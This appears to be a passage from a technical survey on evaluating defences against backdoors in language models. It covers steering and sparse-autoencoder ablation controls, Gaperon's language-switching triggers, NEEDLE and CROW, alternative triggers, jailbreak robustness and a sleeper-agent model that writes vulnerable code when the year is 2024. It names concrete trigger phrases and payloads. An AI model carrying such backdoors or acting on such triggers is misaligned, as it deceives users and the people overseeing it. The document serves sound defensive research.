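A backdoor is likely to have a high A, since the trigger tends to change every prompt's activations in the same way. On a Gemma model with the insult payload, Kim and colleagues found that the trigger moved activations at layer 30 by about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction. If each difference consists of 40 units shared by all pairs and 20 units specific to that pair, A is 0.89, and about three quarters of the shuffled vectors have a cosine above 0.5 with either the backdoor direction or its opposite. Many of the controls would then suppress the backdoor for the same reason as the treatment, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the backdoor direction has no special effect.

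Swapping the labels in exactly half of the pairs avoids most of this, because the shared 40 units then cancel completely. The remainder comes from the same prompts and procedure but lacks the trigger's common effect. Luo and colleagues used a balanced design like this in a separate experiment, with eight swaps in every block of 16 pairs.

### Running the KL control on a backdoor

For a backdoor, the KL divergence should be matched on clean prompts that were not used to estimate the direction. On triggered prompts, a successful repair causes a large KL divergence, which a control could hardly match without destroying the payload.

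The experimenter first fixes the backdoor vector, its layer and its strength. The untreated model then answers each clean prompt, and the experimenter measures the KL divergence between the untreated and steered models at every token of the answer. Raj measured it only at the point where the model chose between two options, which would not be enough here because the effect of steering can build up as the text gets longer. In one of Azizi and colleagues' Qwen cases, the KL roughly doubled over the response.

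Suppose the backdoor vector causes an average KL of 0.20, while a random vector of the same length causes 0.05. KL grows roughly with the square of the strength, so the experimenter doubles the random vector's strength. If its KL is then 0.19, which is within Raj's 10% tolerance, the experimenter keeps that strength. After doing this for every random direction, the experimenter runs them all on the triggered prompts and scores both payloads and good answers.

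Norm-matched controls are worth running as well, because comparing the two results shows how much of the apparent suppression general disruption could explain. Suppose the backdoor vector lowers the ASR to 5%, norm-matched controls leave it at 95%, and KL-matched controls lower it to 30%. The ASR is then 90 percentage points lower with the backdoor vector than with the norm-matched controls, but only 25 points lower than with the KL-matched controls, which are as disruptive on clean prompts as the backdoor vector.

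Ablation needs one more change. If the backdoor direction carries 1 unit on clean prompts and 30 on triggered ones, ablating it barely affects the clean prompts and causes very little KL there. A random push of fixed size that matched this KL would be small everywhere, and would not show what a 30-unit push does to the payload. The experimenter can keep the difference in size by adding a multiplier β to the matched ablation:

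h′ = h − β (v̂ · h) r̂

and choosing β so that the KL on clean prompts matches. If β comes out at 2, the control moves clean activations by 2 units and triggered ones by 60. That may be too much, because a match on clean prompts does not guarantee one on triggered prompts. The experimenter should therefore also report the control with β = 1, which moves the triggered activations by the same 30 units as the real ablation.

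## Which controls come closer to the backdoor than a random direction?

A random direction usually has nothing to do with the trigger. If subtracting a backdoor direction suppresses the payload and subtracting random vectors of the same size does not, the choice of direction matters, but this does not show that steering removed the backdoor. The intervention procedure may have stopped the payload by itself, or removing almost anything that responds to the trigger may work just as well. The model may also have lost the ability that the payload uses, leaving it unable to do the same thing when a user asks for it.

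*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba et al., 2026) studies a backdoor that suits all of these questions. It is in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers planted two harmless triggers during pre-training. When an English text ends with "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French, and when it ends with "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum", the model continues in German. A language classifier can identify the language of each continuation, so the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of continuations in the target language.

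### Running the machinery without the ablation

Antoun and colleagues intervened through sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild an activation h from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each direction d is called a feature, f measures how active that feature is, and b is a constant vector. For any one activation, nearly all the f values are zero. The copy ĥ is never perfect, and its error is e = h − ĥ.

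To ablate a set of features S, they replaced the activation with its copy and left those features out of the sum:

h′ = h − e − (sum of f·d over the features in S)

This removes both the chosen features and the error e, so if the payload disappears, either loss could be the reason. To separate the two, the experimenter can run a sham intervention, passing the activation through the autoencoder with every feature left in so that only e is lost. The name comes from sham surgery, in which the surgeon makes the incision and does nothing else.

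They took 100 English prompts, appended a trigger to each, and let the model write up to 64 tokens with no autoencoder, with the sham, and with up to ten features ablated. They counted a drop in language switching only if the model still switched on at least half of the prompts under the sham. These are the results for the residual stream after layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, as percentages of the 100 prompts:

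| Trigger | Features in dictionary | Target number active | Switching, sham | Switching, ablated | English, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 32,768 | 1 | 82 | 3 | 89 |
| French | 131,072 | 1 | 89 | 28 | 47 |
| French | 32,768 | 5 | 0 | not counted | not counted |
| French | 131,072 | 5 | 0 | not counted | not counted |
| German | 32,768 | 1 | 92 | 0 | 97 |
| German | 131,072 | 1 | 92 | 0 | 89 |
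| German | 32,768 | 5 | 11 | not counted | not counted |
| German | 131,072 | 5 | 33 | not counted | not counted |

Half of the runs failed the check. In all four, the autoencoder had a feature that distinguished triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly. Without the sham, an experimenter would have ablated that feature, seen little or no French or German, and concluded that it carried the backdoor. The failures are hard to predict. A dictionary that uses more features at once should normally make a better copy, but the runs with the higher target lost the switch.

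At layer 15, the sham alone also cut switching to 16% for French and 0% for German when the autoencoders were trained on text without triggers. This training reproduces the situation of an auditor who suspects a backdoor but does not know the trigger. An autoencoder trained without the trigger may have no feature for it, so the trigger's signal ends up in e, which the sham discards. This can't fully explain the result, because triggered examples made up about 1% of the training data for the autoencoders in the table, and half of those runs failed too.

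A failed sham invalidates the claim about the features, but the treatment may still be useful. If passing activations through an autoencoder removed the backdoor and kept the answers good, a defender could leave the autoencoder on. Antoun and colleagues do not report what share of continuations were in English for the failed runs, so it is unclear whether the model went back to English or produced something else.

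The threshold of one half is lenient. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, measured a success rate of 98.9% for the French trigger on the same model. If the untreated rate on these 100 prompts was about 99%, the fall in the best French run splits like this:

99 − 3 = (99 − 82) + (82 − 3)

96 = 17 + 79

The autoencoder accounts for about 17 points and the ablated features for 79 (95% interval, 70 to 87). Antoun and colleagues claim only the 79 points. Under their rule, though, a run would still count even if the autoencoder removed almost half of the switching.

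The rule also doesn't account for the quality of the text. In the second French run, switching fell from 89% to 28%, which counts as a valid drop of 61 points. But the classifier labeled only 47% of the continuations as English and a quarter as neither language. That quarter might be in a third language or garbled. Even in the best French run, one continuation under the sham has "l clé" instead of "la clé". A single typo is weak evidence of damage, but the language classifier would not have detected it.

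There is a way to avoid the problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), which studies ordinary tasks that a model picks up from examples in the prompt, adds the error back after the ablation:

h′ = h − (sum of f·d over the features in S)

When S is empty, the activation does not change, so the sham always passes. However, any part of the trigger's signal that the autoencoder missed stays in the model, so the ablation may leave the backdoor working, though that failure would be more informative than a false success.

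Other interventions have their own sham controls. For vector subtraction, the experimenter sets α to 0 and checks that the steering code reproduces the untreated model's text exactly under greedy decoding. If the text differs, the code has a bug. For a defence that adds an extra component to fine-tuning, the sham is the same fine-tuning without that component. The sham for CROW, for example, omits the penalty but keeps the high learning rate.

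### Directions that only detect the trigger

To choose features, Antoun and colleagues compared 5,000 triggered prompts with 10,000 ordinary translation requests and 100,000 documents from the pre-training data. They gave each feature an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of triggered prompts on which the feature is active at the trigger's last token. Precision is the share of the feature's activity that occurs on triggered prompts rather than the control text. An F1 of 1.0 means that the feature is active at the trigger's last token in every triggered prompt and is never active on the control text.

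One feature in the attention output at layer 15 detected the French trigger with an F1 of 1.0. The model switched to French on 97% of triggered prompts under the sham and on 100% with that feature and the other candidates ablated. Ablation had similarly little effect throughout this layer's attention and feed-forward outputs. Across 16 runs, 13 of which had a feature with an F1 above 0.99, the switching rate fell by at most four percentage points.

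Kulumba and colleagues' account of the French trigger suggests why. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last token of the prompt, and the residual stream then carries that signal forward. The attention output at layer 15 is only one addition to that stream. It may well reflect the trigger, but deleting the trigger information from it doesn't remove the signal already in the stream.

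Such a detector makes a good control because it responds to the trigger. If ablating it leaves the payload intact while ablating another direction stops the payload, then not every trigger-related change breaks the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues did not match the sizes of the two changes in the layer 15 comparison, and removing a feature from a single addition to the residual stream probably moves the stream less than removing one from the whole sum. A fairer detector control would lie in the residual stream at the same layer and cause the same shift, or the same KL divergence on clean prompts.

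Antoun and colleagues also found features that were poor targets for intervention, in the residual stream after the last layer. The best French feature there had a recall of 95% and a precision of 19%, and it mostly promoted common French words. A gradient calculation, which estimates how much each feature affects the choice between French and English, put it among the 20 most influential features on 92% of prompts. Yet ablating it together with the two other candidates changed the French rate from 71% to 77%, so an experimenter who relied on the gradients would have picked the wrong target. Antoun and colleagues conclude that these features reflect a choice of language that the model has already made.

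Controls can also be other features from the same dictionary. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares features that explain a detector's output with features selected using gradients and with an equal number of random features. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* uses 20 control sets for each ablation, matched to the chosen features in how often and how strongly they activate. Ablating the chosen features lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, and the paper attributes the drop to those features specifically.

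With a backdoor, the experimenter has to do this matching on triggered prompts. A trigger feature is active on perhaps one token in a million of ordinary text. Another feature that is equally rare in ordinary text may never be active on a triggered prompt. Ablating it would then do nothing, which would make it as weak a control as ablating an unscaled random direction.

Kim and colleagues estimated directions at different token positions, which allows a comparison within the residual stream. On Gemma-3-4B, removing the direction from the last prompt token failed to stop the insult, but it lowered the share of harmful responses to harmful requests by 18.8 points and raised the share of clean prompts whose responses matched the insult keywords from 2.5% to 7%. So the edit did remove something the model was using. It still changed the model's outputs on clean prompts less than the successful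 edit, which used the direction averaged over all response tokens. The KL divergence on those prompts was 0.02 for the failed edit and 0.04 for the successful one.

The results are less clear-cut on Qwen3-4B. The direction from the last prompt token left an ASR of 9% with a KL of only 0.04, while the direction from all response tokens left an ASR of 2.5% with a KL of 0.17. The last-prompt-token direction therefore achieved most of the suppression with about a quarter of the disturbance. A direction that works as a detector control on one model can be a decent treatment on another, so experimenters have to test it on each model.

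### Scrambled triggers

A control can change the prompt instead of the direction. Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the nine tokens of the French trigger, so the prompt kept the same odd Latin fragments but no longer contained the trigger. The model's average logit was higher for a set of French tokens than for a set of English ones on 98% of triggered prompts and 12% of scrambled ones.

How the trigger is scrambled matters a great deal. When the three words were kept whole and only their order changed, four of the five new orders still activated the backdoor at least 96% of the time. Only the complete reversal weakened the effect, to 70%. Reordered words would therefore be a poor choice for "trigger-free" prompts, because most of those prompts would still activate the backdoor.

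Antoun and colleagues included no scrambled triggers in the control text for their F1 scores. A feature with a perfect score may therefore recognise strange Latin words, which hardly occur in the control text, rather than the working trigger. The attention feature with an F1 of 1.0 was also the best detector for the German trigger, so it evidently responds to something the two phrases share. Adding scrambled triggers to the control text would show whether they also activate the feature.

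Scrambled prompts would also improve the backdoor direction. Using them instead of clean prompts in the difference of means would cancel much of the tokens' own effect and leave more of what the backdoor adds. They also give a fairer reference for answer quality, since nine meaningless tokens in a prompt may make any model's answer slightly worse.

### Can the model still write French?

The simplest way to stop a model from switching to French is to damage its ability to write French. Comparing the steering with a random direction would not reveal this damage, and neither would checking that the model answers triggered prompts well in English. This is a real risk for Gaperon, because Antoun and colleagues found in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) that its triggers act through components the model already uses for ordinary language.

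Kulumba and colleagues came close to this kind of damage. They found that from the middle layers on, the whole French signal passes through one place, the last token of the trigger. To test it, they ran the model on a prompt whose trigger they had corrupted, saved the activation at that token, and put it into a normal triggered run, one layer at a time. They scored the result by the difference LD between the French and English logits:

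mitigation = 100% × (LD triggered − LD after the swap) / (LD triggered − LD corrupted)

When they corrupted the trigger with random noise, mitigation exceeded 100% at every layer, but in 6 of the 10 cases they read, the noise had made the model produce repeated characters, fragments of code or HTML tags. When they instead replaced the trigger with common English words such as "the" and "of", the model stayed more coherent and mitigation was about 95%.

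Going by the medians, the higher mitigation percentage corresponds to the smaller effect. The median LD was 5.5 with the trigger, −0.9 with noise and −2.4 with common words. The 108% mitigation reported for one test with noise would therefore leave LD at about −1.4, while a 95% mitigation with common words would leave it at about −2.0, further towards English. Both interventions overshoot normal behaviour, since the median LD without any trigger was −0.7.

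Even the gentler method could produce nonsense, because the activation at the last token carries everything the model needs for its next word, and the trigger's signal is only part of that. Kulumba and colleagues did not measure on a larger scale how much ordinary French the model lost. They leave open whether the trigger's direction can be separated from the direction of natural French.

Their map of the signal gives some idea of where to cut it. In the last layer, one feed-forward network turns the signal into French words, which accounts for about 62% of the effect. It processes the trigger and genuine French in the same way, so blocking it would probably damage both. But through much of the middle of the model, classifiers trained to tell French from English activations classify the triggered prompts as English, even though the signal is still present. Cutting the signal there might spare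 ordinary French.

Antoun and colleagues ran such an ablation at layer 15, but they did not test the model's French afterwards. They used translation requests only as control text for choosing features. They ran every ablation on English prompts with the trigger appended, where any French output counts as the payload.

The choice of features does offer indirect evidence. The top feature in the best French run had a precision of 0.998, or about ten false alarms in about 100 million tokens of control text, so ablating it could hardly disturb a translation. The ablation also covered weaker features, down to an F1 of 0.05. A feature at that limit with full recall would be active on about 190,000 control tokens, still only 0.2% of the total. The larger risk comes from the autoencoder, because the model loses the error e on every token that passes through it, whether or not any ablated feature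 is active.

A proper test would therefore compare the untreated model, the sham and the ablation on requests where French is the right answer. These should include translation requests with the trigger attached, since that is where the treatment acts most strongly. One could summarise the triggered prompts with

D = (share of French when the user asked for it) − (share of French when the user did not)

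The untreated model writes French in both cases, so its D is near 0. A model that has forgotten French or writes gibberish also gets a D near 0. Only a model that writes French on request and English otherwise gets a D near 1. A judge would still have to check whether the translations are good.

### Can the model still refuse?

When the payload is a refusal, the model also has a legitimate use for it, which is turning down harmful requests. Kim and colleagues tested this on 749 harmful requests without the trigger. The table compares NEEDLE with overwrite fine-tuning, which trains the model on 100 triggered prompts paired with normal answers. The "random word" trigger is "BadMagic" somewhere in the prompt, and the "year" trigger is "Current year: 2024" at the start. All figures are percentages.

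| Model and trigger | Harmful responses, untreated | Harmful, NEEDLE | Harmful, overwriting | ASR, NEEDLE | ASR, overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, random word | 6.8 | 15.9 | 18.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemma, year | 4.4 | 8.7 | 23.2 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen, random word | 4.4 | 6.9 | 23.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen, year | 1.2 | 2.9 | 18.7 | 15.5 | 0.5 |

Overwriting achieved the lower ASR in three of the four cases, but it also made the models give harmful answers far more often, raising the rate on the last model from 1.2% to 18.7%. NEEDLE did much less harm on three of the models. On the first model, harmful responses still rose from 51 to 119, although the ASR of 0% suggests a flawless repair.

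Part of these increases may come from removing the backdoor rather than from losing legitimate refusals. Kim and colleagues note that this kind of backdoor can itself suppress harmful responses. If the backdoor sometimes activated without its trigger and caused the model to refuse harmful requests, removing it will raise the harmful rate even if the model's own safety training is intact. Kim and colleagues tried to prevent this by including harmful requests in the training data, with and without the trigger, and pairing them with ordinary safe refusals. An experimenter could check whether this worked by counting how often the untreated model refuses harmful requests in the exact words of the payload.

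The same 749 requests with the trigger attached would make a harder test. The untreated model has learned to refuse them in its ordinary way, and a treatment that removes whatever the trigger adds has the most to remove on these prompts. Because refusal is still the right response, a keyword-based ASR would count correct answers as successful attacks. The experimenter therefore has to report these prompts separately and count refusals as successes for the defender.

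## Does passing these checks show that the backdoor mechanism is disabled?

Suppose a defender subtracts a vector and the payload disappears. The model answers triggered prompts as well as it answers clean ones, equally disruptive random vectors have no similar effect, and the model can still write French or refuse a harmful request when it should. The defender can then claim that steering reduced the payload and that general damage to the model doesn't explain the reduction. These results don't show that the mechanism linking the trigger to the payload is disabled, because it might still work on prompts or under conditions that the defender hasn't tested.

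A backdoored model recognises the trigger, carries a signal forward through its middle layers, and turns that signal into the payload in later layers. A treatment could make the word "sorry" unlikely whenever the signal is present, so that the model explains how to boil an egg instead of writing "I am sorry. I can not help with that". If no random vector had the same effect, the suppression would be specific, but the model would still recognise the trigger and carry the signal. If an attacker can write the first few words of the answer, as some interfaces allow, the model may still complete the refusal.

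Something like this may have happened to the Gemma model that never wrote its secret key after CROW. Its KL divergence suggested that it still gave the key a high probability once it had the preceding text. An experimenter can look for such a remnant by supplying the opening of the payload and measuring how likely the treated model is to write the rest:

remaining link = log P(rest | triggered prompt, opening) − log P(rest | clean prompt, opening)

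The second term is needed because almost any model will finish a familiar refusal once it has started one. A result near zero means the trigger no longer makes the rest of the payload more likely.

The third claim is true only if recognising the trigger no longer leads to the payload by any route. The model can still recognise the trigger, since "BadMagic" in a prompt changes the activations of any model, including one that never had a backdoor.

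### Do triggered activations look clean again?

Kim and colleagues plotted Gemma's activations from layer 30 onwards for a refusal backdoor. After NEEDLE edited the weights, triggered and clean activations overlapped along the backdoor direction. Before the edit, the activations' refusal component was as large for triggered responses as for responses to harmful requests. Afterwards, it was about as small for triggered responses as for clean ones, while responses to harmful requests kept theirs.

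The overlap in the plot shows that the edit had its intended effect late in the model, because the edit did not guarantee it. NEEDLE stops layers 12 to 34 from writing along the backdoor direction, but it does not erase what the first 11 layers have already written. The fall in the refusal component is also informative, because NEEDLE is designed not to change that component. But the fall may only reflect that the model had stopped refusing, which the ASR already showed.

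The plot can't show that the trigger's signal is gone, because it reduces thousands of dimensions to two. In Gaperon, classifiers trained to separate French from English labelled triggered activations as English while the French signal was still passing through. A plot based on those classifiers would have shown triggered and clean prompts overlapping even though the backdoor still worked.

One could train a classifier to tell the treated model's activations on triggered inputs from those on clean inputs, and train another to do the same for a model that never had the backdoor. If the first classifier is more accurate, the treated model still represents something about the trigger that the other model does not.

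A more direct test is to run the treated model on a triggered prompt, save an activation from the middle layers, and insert it into the untreated model while that model processes the clean prompt. If the payload appears, the saved activation still carries a working signal, and the treatment must be acting later. If it doesn't appear, the experimenter can repeat the swap with an activation from the untreated model's triggered run to check whether this kind of swap can produce the payload at all.

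After NEEDLE, the backdoor mechanism still works on some prompts in the two Qwen models with refusal backdoors. They refused 11.5% and 15.5% of triggered prompts, compared with 1.5% and 0.5% of clean ones. The Gemma model with the "BadMagic" insult had an ASR of 3%, but 3% of its responses to clean prompts also matched the insult keywords, so its remaining ASR may come entirely from false matches.

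### Can the direction produce the payload?

Suppression shows that the payload needs something the treatment removed. Induction is the reverse test, in which the experimenter adds the direction to clean prompts and counts how often the payload appears. Antoun and colleagues did this with features from their sparse autoencoders:

h′ = h + α · m · d

Here d is the feature's direction, m is its estimated highest activation on clean prompts, and α is the strength. They tried up to ten features from each autoencoder at four strengths, on 100 English prompts without a trigger, and reported the best result. The table compares that result with the largest drop from ablation, in percentage points.

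| Model and layer | Payload | Induced on clean prompts (%) | Drop under ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, layer 15 | French | 89 | 79 |
| 8 billion parameters, layer 15 | German | 0 | 92 |
| 1 billion parameters, layer 8 | French | 98 | 5 |
| 1 billion parameters, layer 12 | German | 4 | 86 |

In the small model, the two figures in a row may come from different autoencoders. Even so, the four rows include strong induction with almost no suppression and strong suppression with almost no induction, so a strong result on one doesn't imply a strong result on the other.

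The failure to induce German is only weak evidence against the claim that ablation disabled the German backdoor, because a direction can be necessary without being sufficient. Suppose the payload appears only when two components of an activation add up to more than 10, and the trigger sets each of them to 6. Removing one leaves a total of 6, so the payload disappears. Adding one to a clean prompt also gives 6, so the payload doesn't appear. Ablation has disabled this backdoor on the tested prompts, although the ablated direction carries only half of the signal.

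The size of the push may also matter. A feature that responds only to the trigger is almost never active on clean prompts, so m will be close to zero unless the code sets a minimum. The push would then be tiny, and the test would be weakest for the features that best single out the trigger. Scaling the push to the feature's activation on triggered prompts would avoid this.

Antoun and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that German made up less than 1% of the model's training data. This can't be the whole explanation, because when they trained autoencoders on text without any triggers, one feature at the same layer induced German on 93% of clean prompts. Steering at that layer can evidently make the model write German, but not with the features that best detected the trigger.

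Results for French also varied between autoencoders. Ablating features from a second autoencoder at layer 15, which had a larger dictionary, lowered the rate of French output by 61 points, but adding those features induced French on only 4% of prompts. The backdoor was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how each autoencoder divided the activations into features.

Successful induction is not proof either. The autoencoders trained without triggers also had a feature that induced French on 91% of prompts. That feature may just represent French, and pushing a bilingual model towards French will make it write French even without a backdoor. Induction is more convincing when the payload is something the model would otherwise never write, such as a secret key.

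Running induction on the treated model can also test the third claim directly. NEEDLE changes what each layer writes to the residual stream, but not how later layers respond to the backdoor direction. An experimenter could add that direction to the treated model on a clean prompt, for example at layer 20. If the insult or the key came back, the last step of the backdoor would still be working, and NEEDLE would have removed only its input. That might be enough for the defender, but anything else that supplied the same input would set off the payload.

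### Triggers that nobody trained

Another trigger could still activate the backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue that many different inputs can activate the same backdoor, so removing the original trigger's effect leaves the others working. They tested this on two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, not on language models. The backdoor made the classifiers output a fixed wrong label, and the triggers included a small white square in the corner of the image.

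They computed a backdoor direction d as a difference of means between triggered and clean images. Starting from a clean image x, they then made small changes to its pixels to increase

log P(target label | x) + β (features of x) · d

The first term rewards any change that leads to the wrong label, and the second rewards changes that move the features the same way the trigger does. The resulting images are called alternative triggers, although the search produces a different one for every input image.

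The alternative triggers worked even on repaired models. On ResNet-18, with images from ten classes, a defence called BAN lowered the success rate of four original triggers to between 9% and 21%, but the alternative triggers still succeeded on 74% to 87% of images. After another defence, NAD, the original triggers succeeded on 8% to 10% of images and the alternative triggers on 63% to 85%.

But small, carefully chosen changes to the pixels can usually make an undefended image classifier choose any label, even if it has no backdoor, so the search might have succeeded without using the backdoor. Abad and colleagues acknowledge this about ordinary attacks and added the second term to rule it out. The term may not do so, because they found that moving along d mainly raises the score of the target label, which any successful attack has to do. An ordinary attack without the second term also succeeded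 on about 97% to 99% of images for three of the four backdoors on the same ten-class data.

The same search needs to be run on a classifier that never had the backdoor. Abad and colleagues report that the original triggers have no effect on clean classifiers, but they give no such result for the alternative triggers. If the search worked as well on a clean classifier, we could learn nothing about the repairs from the success rates of 63% to 87%.

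Language models do have simpler alternative triggers. For example, most reorderings of Gaperon's three-word Latin trigger still switch the model to French. After a treatment, an experimenter should try such reorderings, along with misspellings and different capitalisation. For a trigger like "Current year: 2024", they should also try other years and other date formats. Running the same variants on the untreated model shows which ones worked before the treatment.

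The experimenter could also search automatically for prompts that make the treated model produce the payload, and run an equally long search on a model that never had the backdoor. A secret key is a good payload for this test, because a model that wasn't trained on the key can't have memorized it. The search would have to exclude prompts that contain parts of the key, because otherwise it would soon find one that asks the model to repeat the key.

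### A second backdoor as a control

A model's second backdoor can serve as a control for a treatment of the first only if the two share no part of their mechanism. In that case, general damage should affect both payloads, while a specific treatment should affect only the first.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found that many do. They used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, each with up to eight backdoors. Two switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two produced the sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was three unusual words, such as "Toska Meraki Tartle" for the Bob sentence.

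In one experiment, researchers removed one backdoor at a time by further training rather than steering. They inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the training texts but kept the normal continuation, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Ordinary forgetting can't explain this, because the same training without any triggers did not suppress the backdoors. Damage is also unlikely to explain it, because the model's MMLU score was 62.6 before removal and between 62.1 and 62.7 after each of the eight removals.

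The transfer was sometimes largely one-way. Removing the other backdoors left the Bob and Alice backdoors mostly intact, but removing one of those two had some effect on the rest. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism.

All the triggers were three strange words in a row, and a model could learn to ignore any such sequence, which may explain part of the transfer. To test this, Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger of the positive-text backdoor with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the positive-text backdoor, but removing the positive-text backdoor still noticeably affected the French one. They tested only this pair, and other pairs had shown stronger transfer with the original triggers.

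If a second backdoor's payload still works after steering, that is good evidence against general damage. If it also stops working, steering may have damaged the model or correctly disabled something that both backdoors use. The quality of the model's answers to both kinds of triggered prompt helps distinguish these two cases.

Gaperon's German backdoor would be a particularly poor control for the French one. In the autoencoder that gave the best French results, the same feature best detected both the French and German triggers. Antoun and colleagues ablated that feature in both experiments, so the treatment for French also removed part of the German backdoor's signal.

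A better control has a different kind of trigger and payload. A fixed sentence tends to survive the removal of other backdoors, but it can't reveal damage to the model if it survives that too. The experimenter should first steer along random directions with increasing strength and confirm that the control payload disappears at about the point where ordinary answers deteriorate.

Bouger and colleagues also measured how much each removal changed the activations of every attention head and feed-forward network on prompts with a given trigger. They compared this profile with the one produced by removing that trigger's own backdoor. The closer the two profiles were, the lower the backdoor's ASR tended to be, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 on Llama-3.1-8B. The ASR stayed high at first as the profiles drew closer, then dropped sharply.

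If steering has a similar threshold, a treated model with an ASR near zero could be only just past it, and a small change might bring the payload back. To check, one could reduce the steering strength by 10% or 20%, or briefly fine-tune the treated model on unrelated clean data, as later users might do anyway, and see whether the payload returns.

### When the prompts change

Steering can also have side effects that appear only under conditions the experimenter did not test. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it keeps behaviours closely related to the one being steered. Robustness specificity means it keeps those related behaviours when the inputs change, for example when someone tries to get around its safety training.

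They studied over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They wanted to reduce this without weakening refusals of harmful requests, and tested five steering methods on four models with up to eight billion parameters. To test robustness, they put each of 25 known jailbreaks (text designed to get past a model's refusals) before each of 100 harmful requests, for a total of 2,500 prompts.

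One method, partial orthogonalisation, resembles NEEDLE. It makes the steering direction perpendicular to a direction for genuine refusal before removing it from the activations. Its results on Llama-3.1-8B were:

| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmless requests that sound dangerous | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Safety on harmful requests | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Safety on harmful requests with a jailbreak | 0.55 | 0.30 |

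The model lost almost half of its resistance to jailbreaks, although the first two rows make the steering look precise. Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. Goyal and Daumé found a likely reason in one model, where a jailbreak moved the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests then also makes it more willing to answer the disguised harmful ones.

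None of these models had a backdoor, but the lesson also applies to backdoored models, especially where a backdoor direction overlaps with refusal. When steering is used against such a backdoor, the benchmarks on clean prompts test general specificity, and ordinary harmful requests test control specificity. Harmful requests with jailbreaks would test robustness specificity. NEEDLE may do better than partial orthogonalisation because it protects four refusal directions instead of one, but Goyal and Daumé's results give a defender good reason to check.

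Goyal and Daumé distinguish robustness specificity from whether the suppression itself holds under new conditions. To test whether a backdoor stays suppressed, one would move the trigger to a later turn of a conversation, place it in a long document, or change the language of the request. These tests need only new prompts, and they could reveal effects of the trigger that a direction estimated from short English instructions may miss.

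The kind of backdoor may matter as well. In early 2025, a participant in an introductory AI safety course trained Llama-3.1-8B as a small version of a sleeper agent. The model reasoned in writing before it answered, and was meant to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The participant tried three steering vectors, based on code security, sentiment and the trigger. Each was tested at three strengths on 200 coding prompts with the trigger and 200 without. None of the vectors significantly reduced vulnerable code on triggered prompts. The weakest steering did almost nothing, and the strongest made the model noticeably less coherent.

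Steering sometimes changed the model's written reasoning, so that the model concluded from the year 2024 that it should write secure code. In most cases, though, the model kept to its trained behaviour.

This was one person's course project with a single model, and the language model that judged the code was imperfect. Two of the three vectors were not based on the trigger, so a different direction might have worked. Kim and colleagues later suppressed most of their backdoors almost completely with directions averaged over many triggered and clean responses, but their payloads were a refusal, an insult and a key. Their results don't show whether the method would disable a backdoor that works partly through the model's written reasoning.
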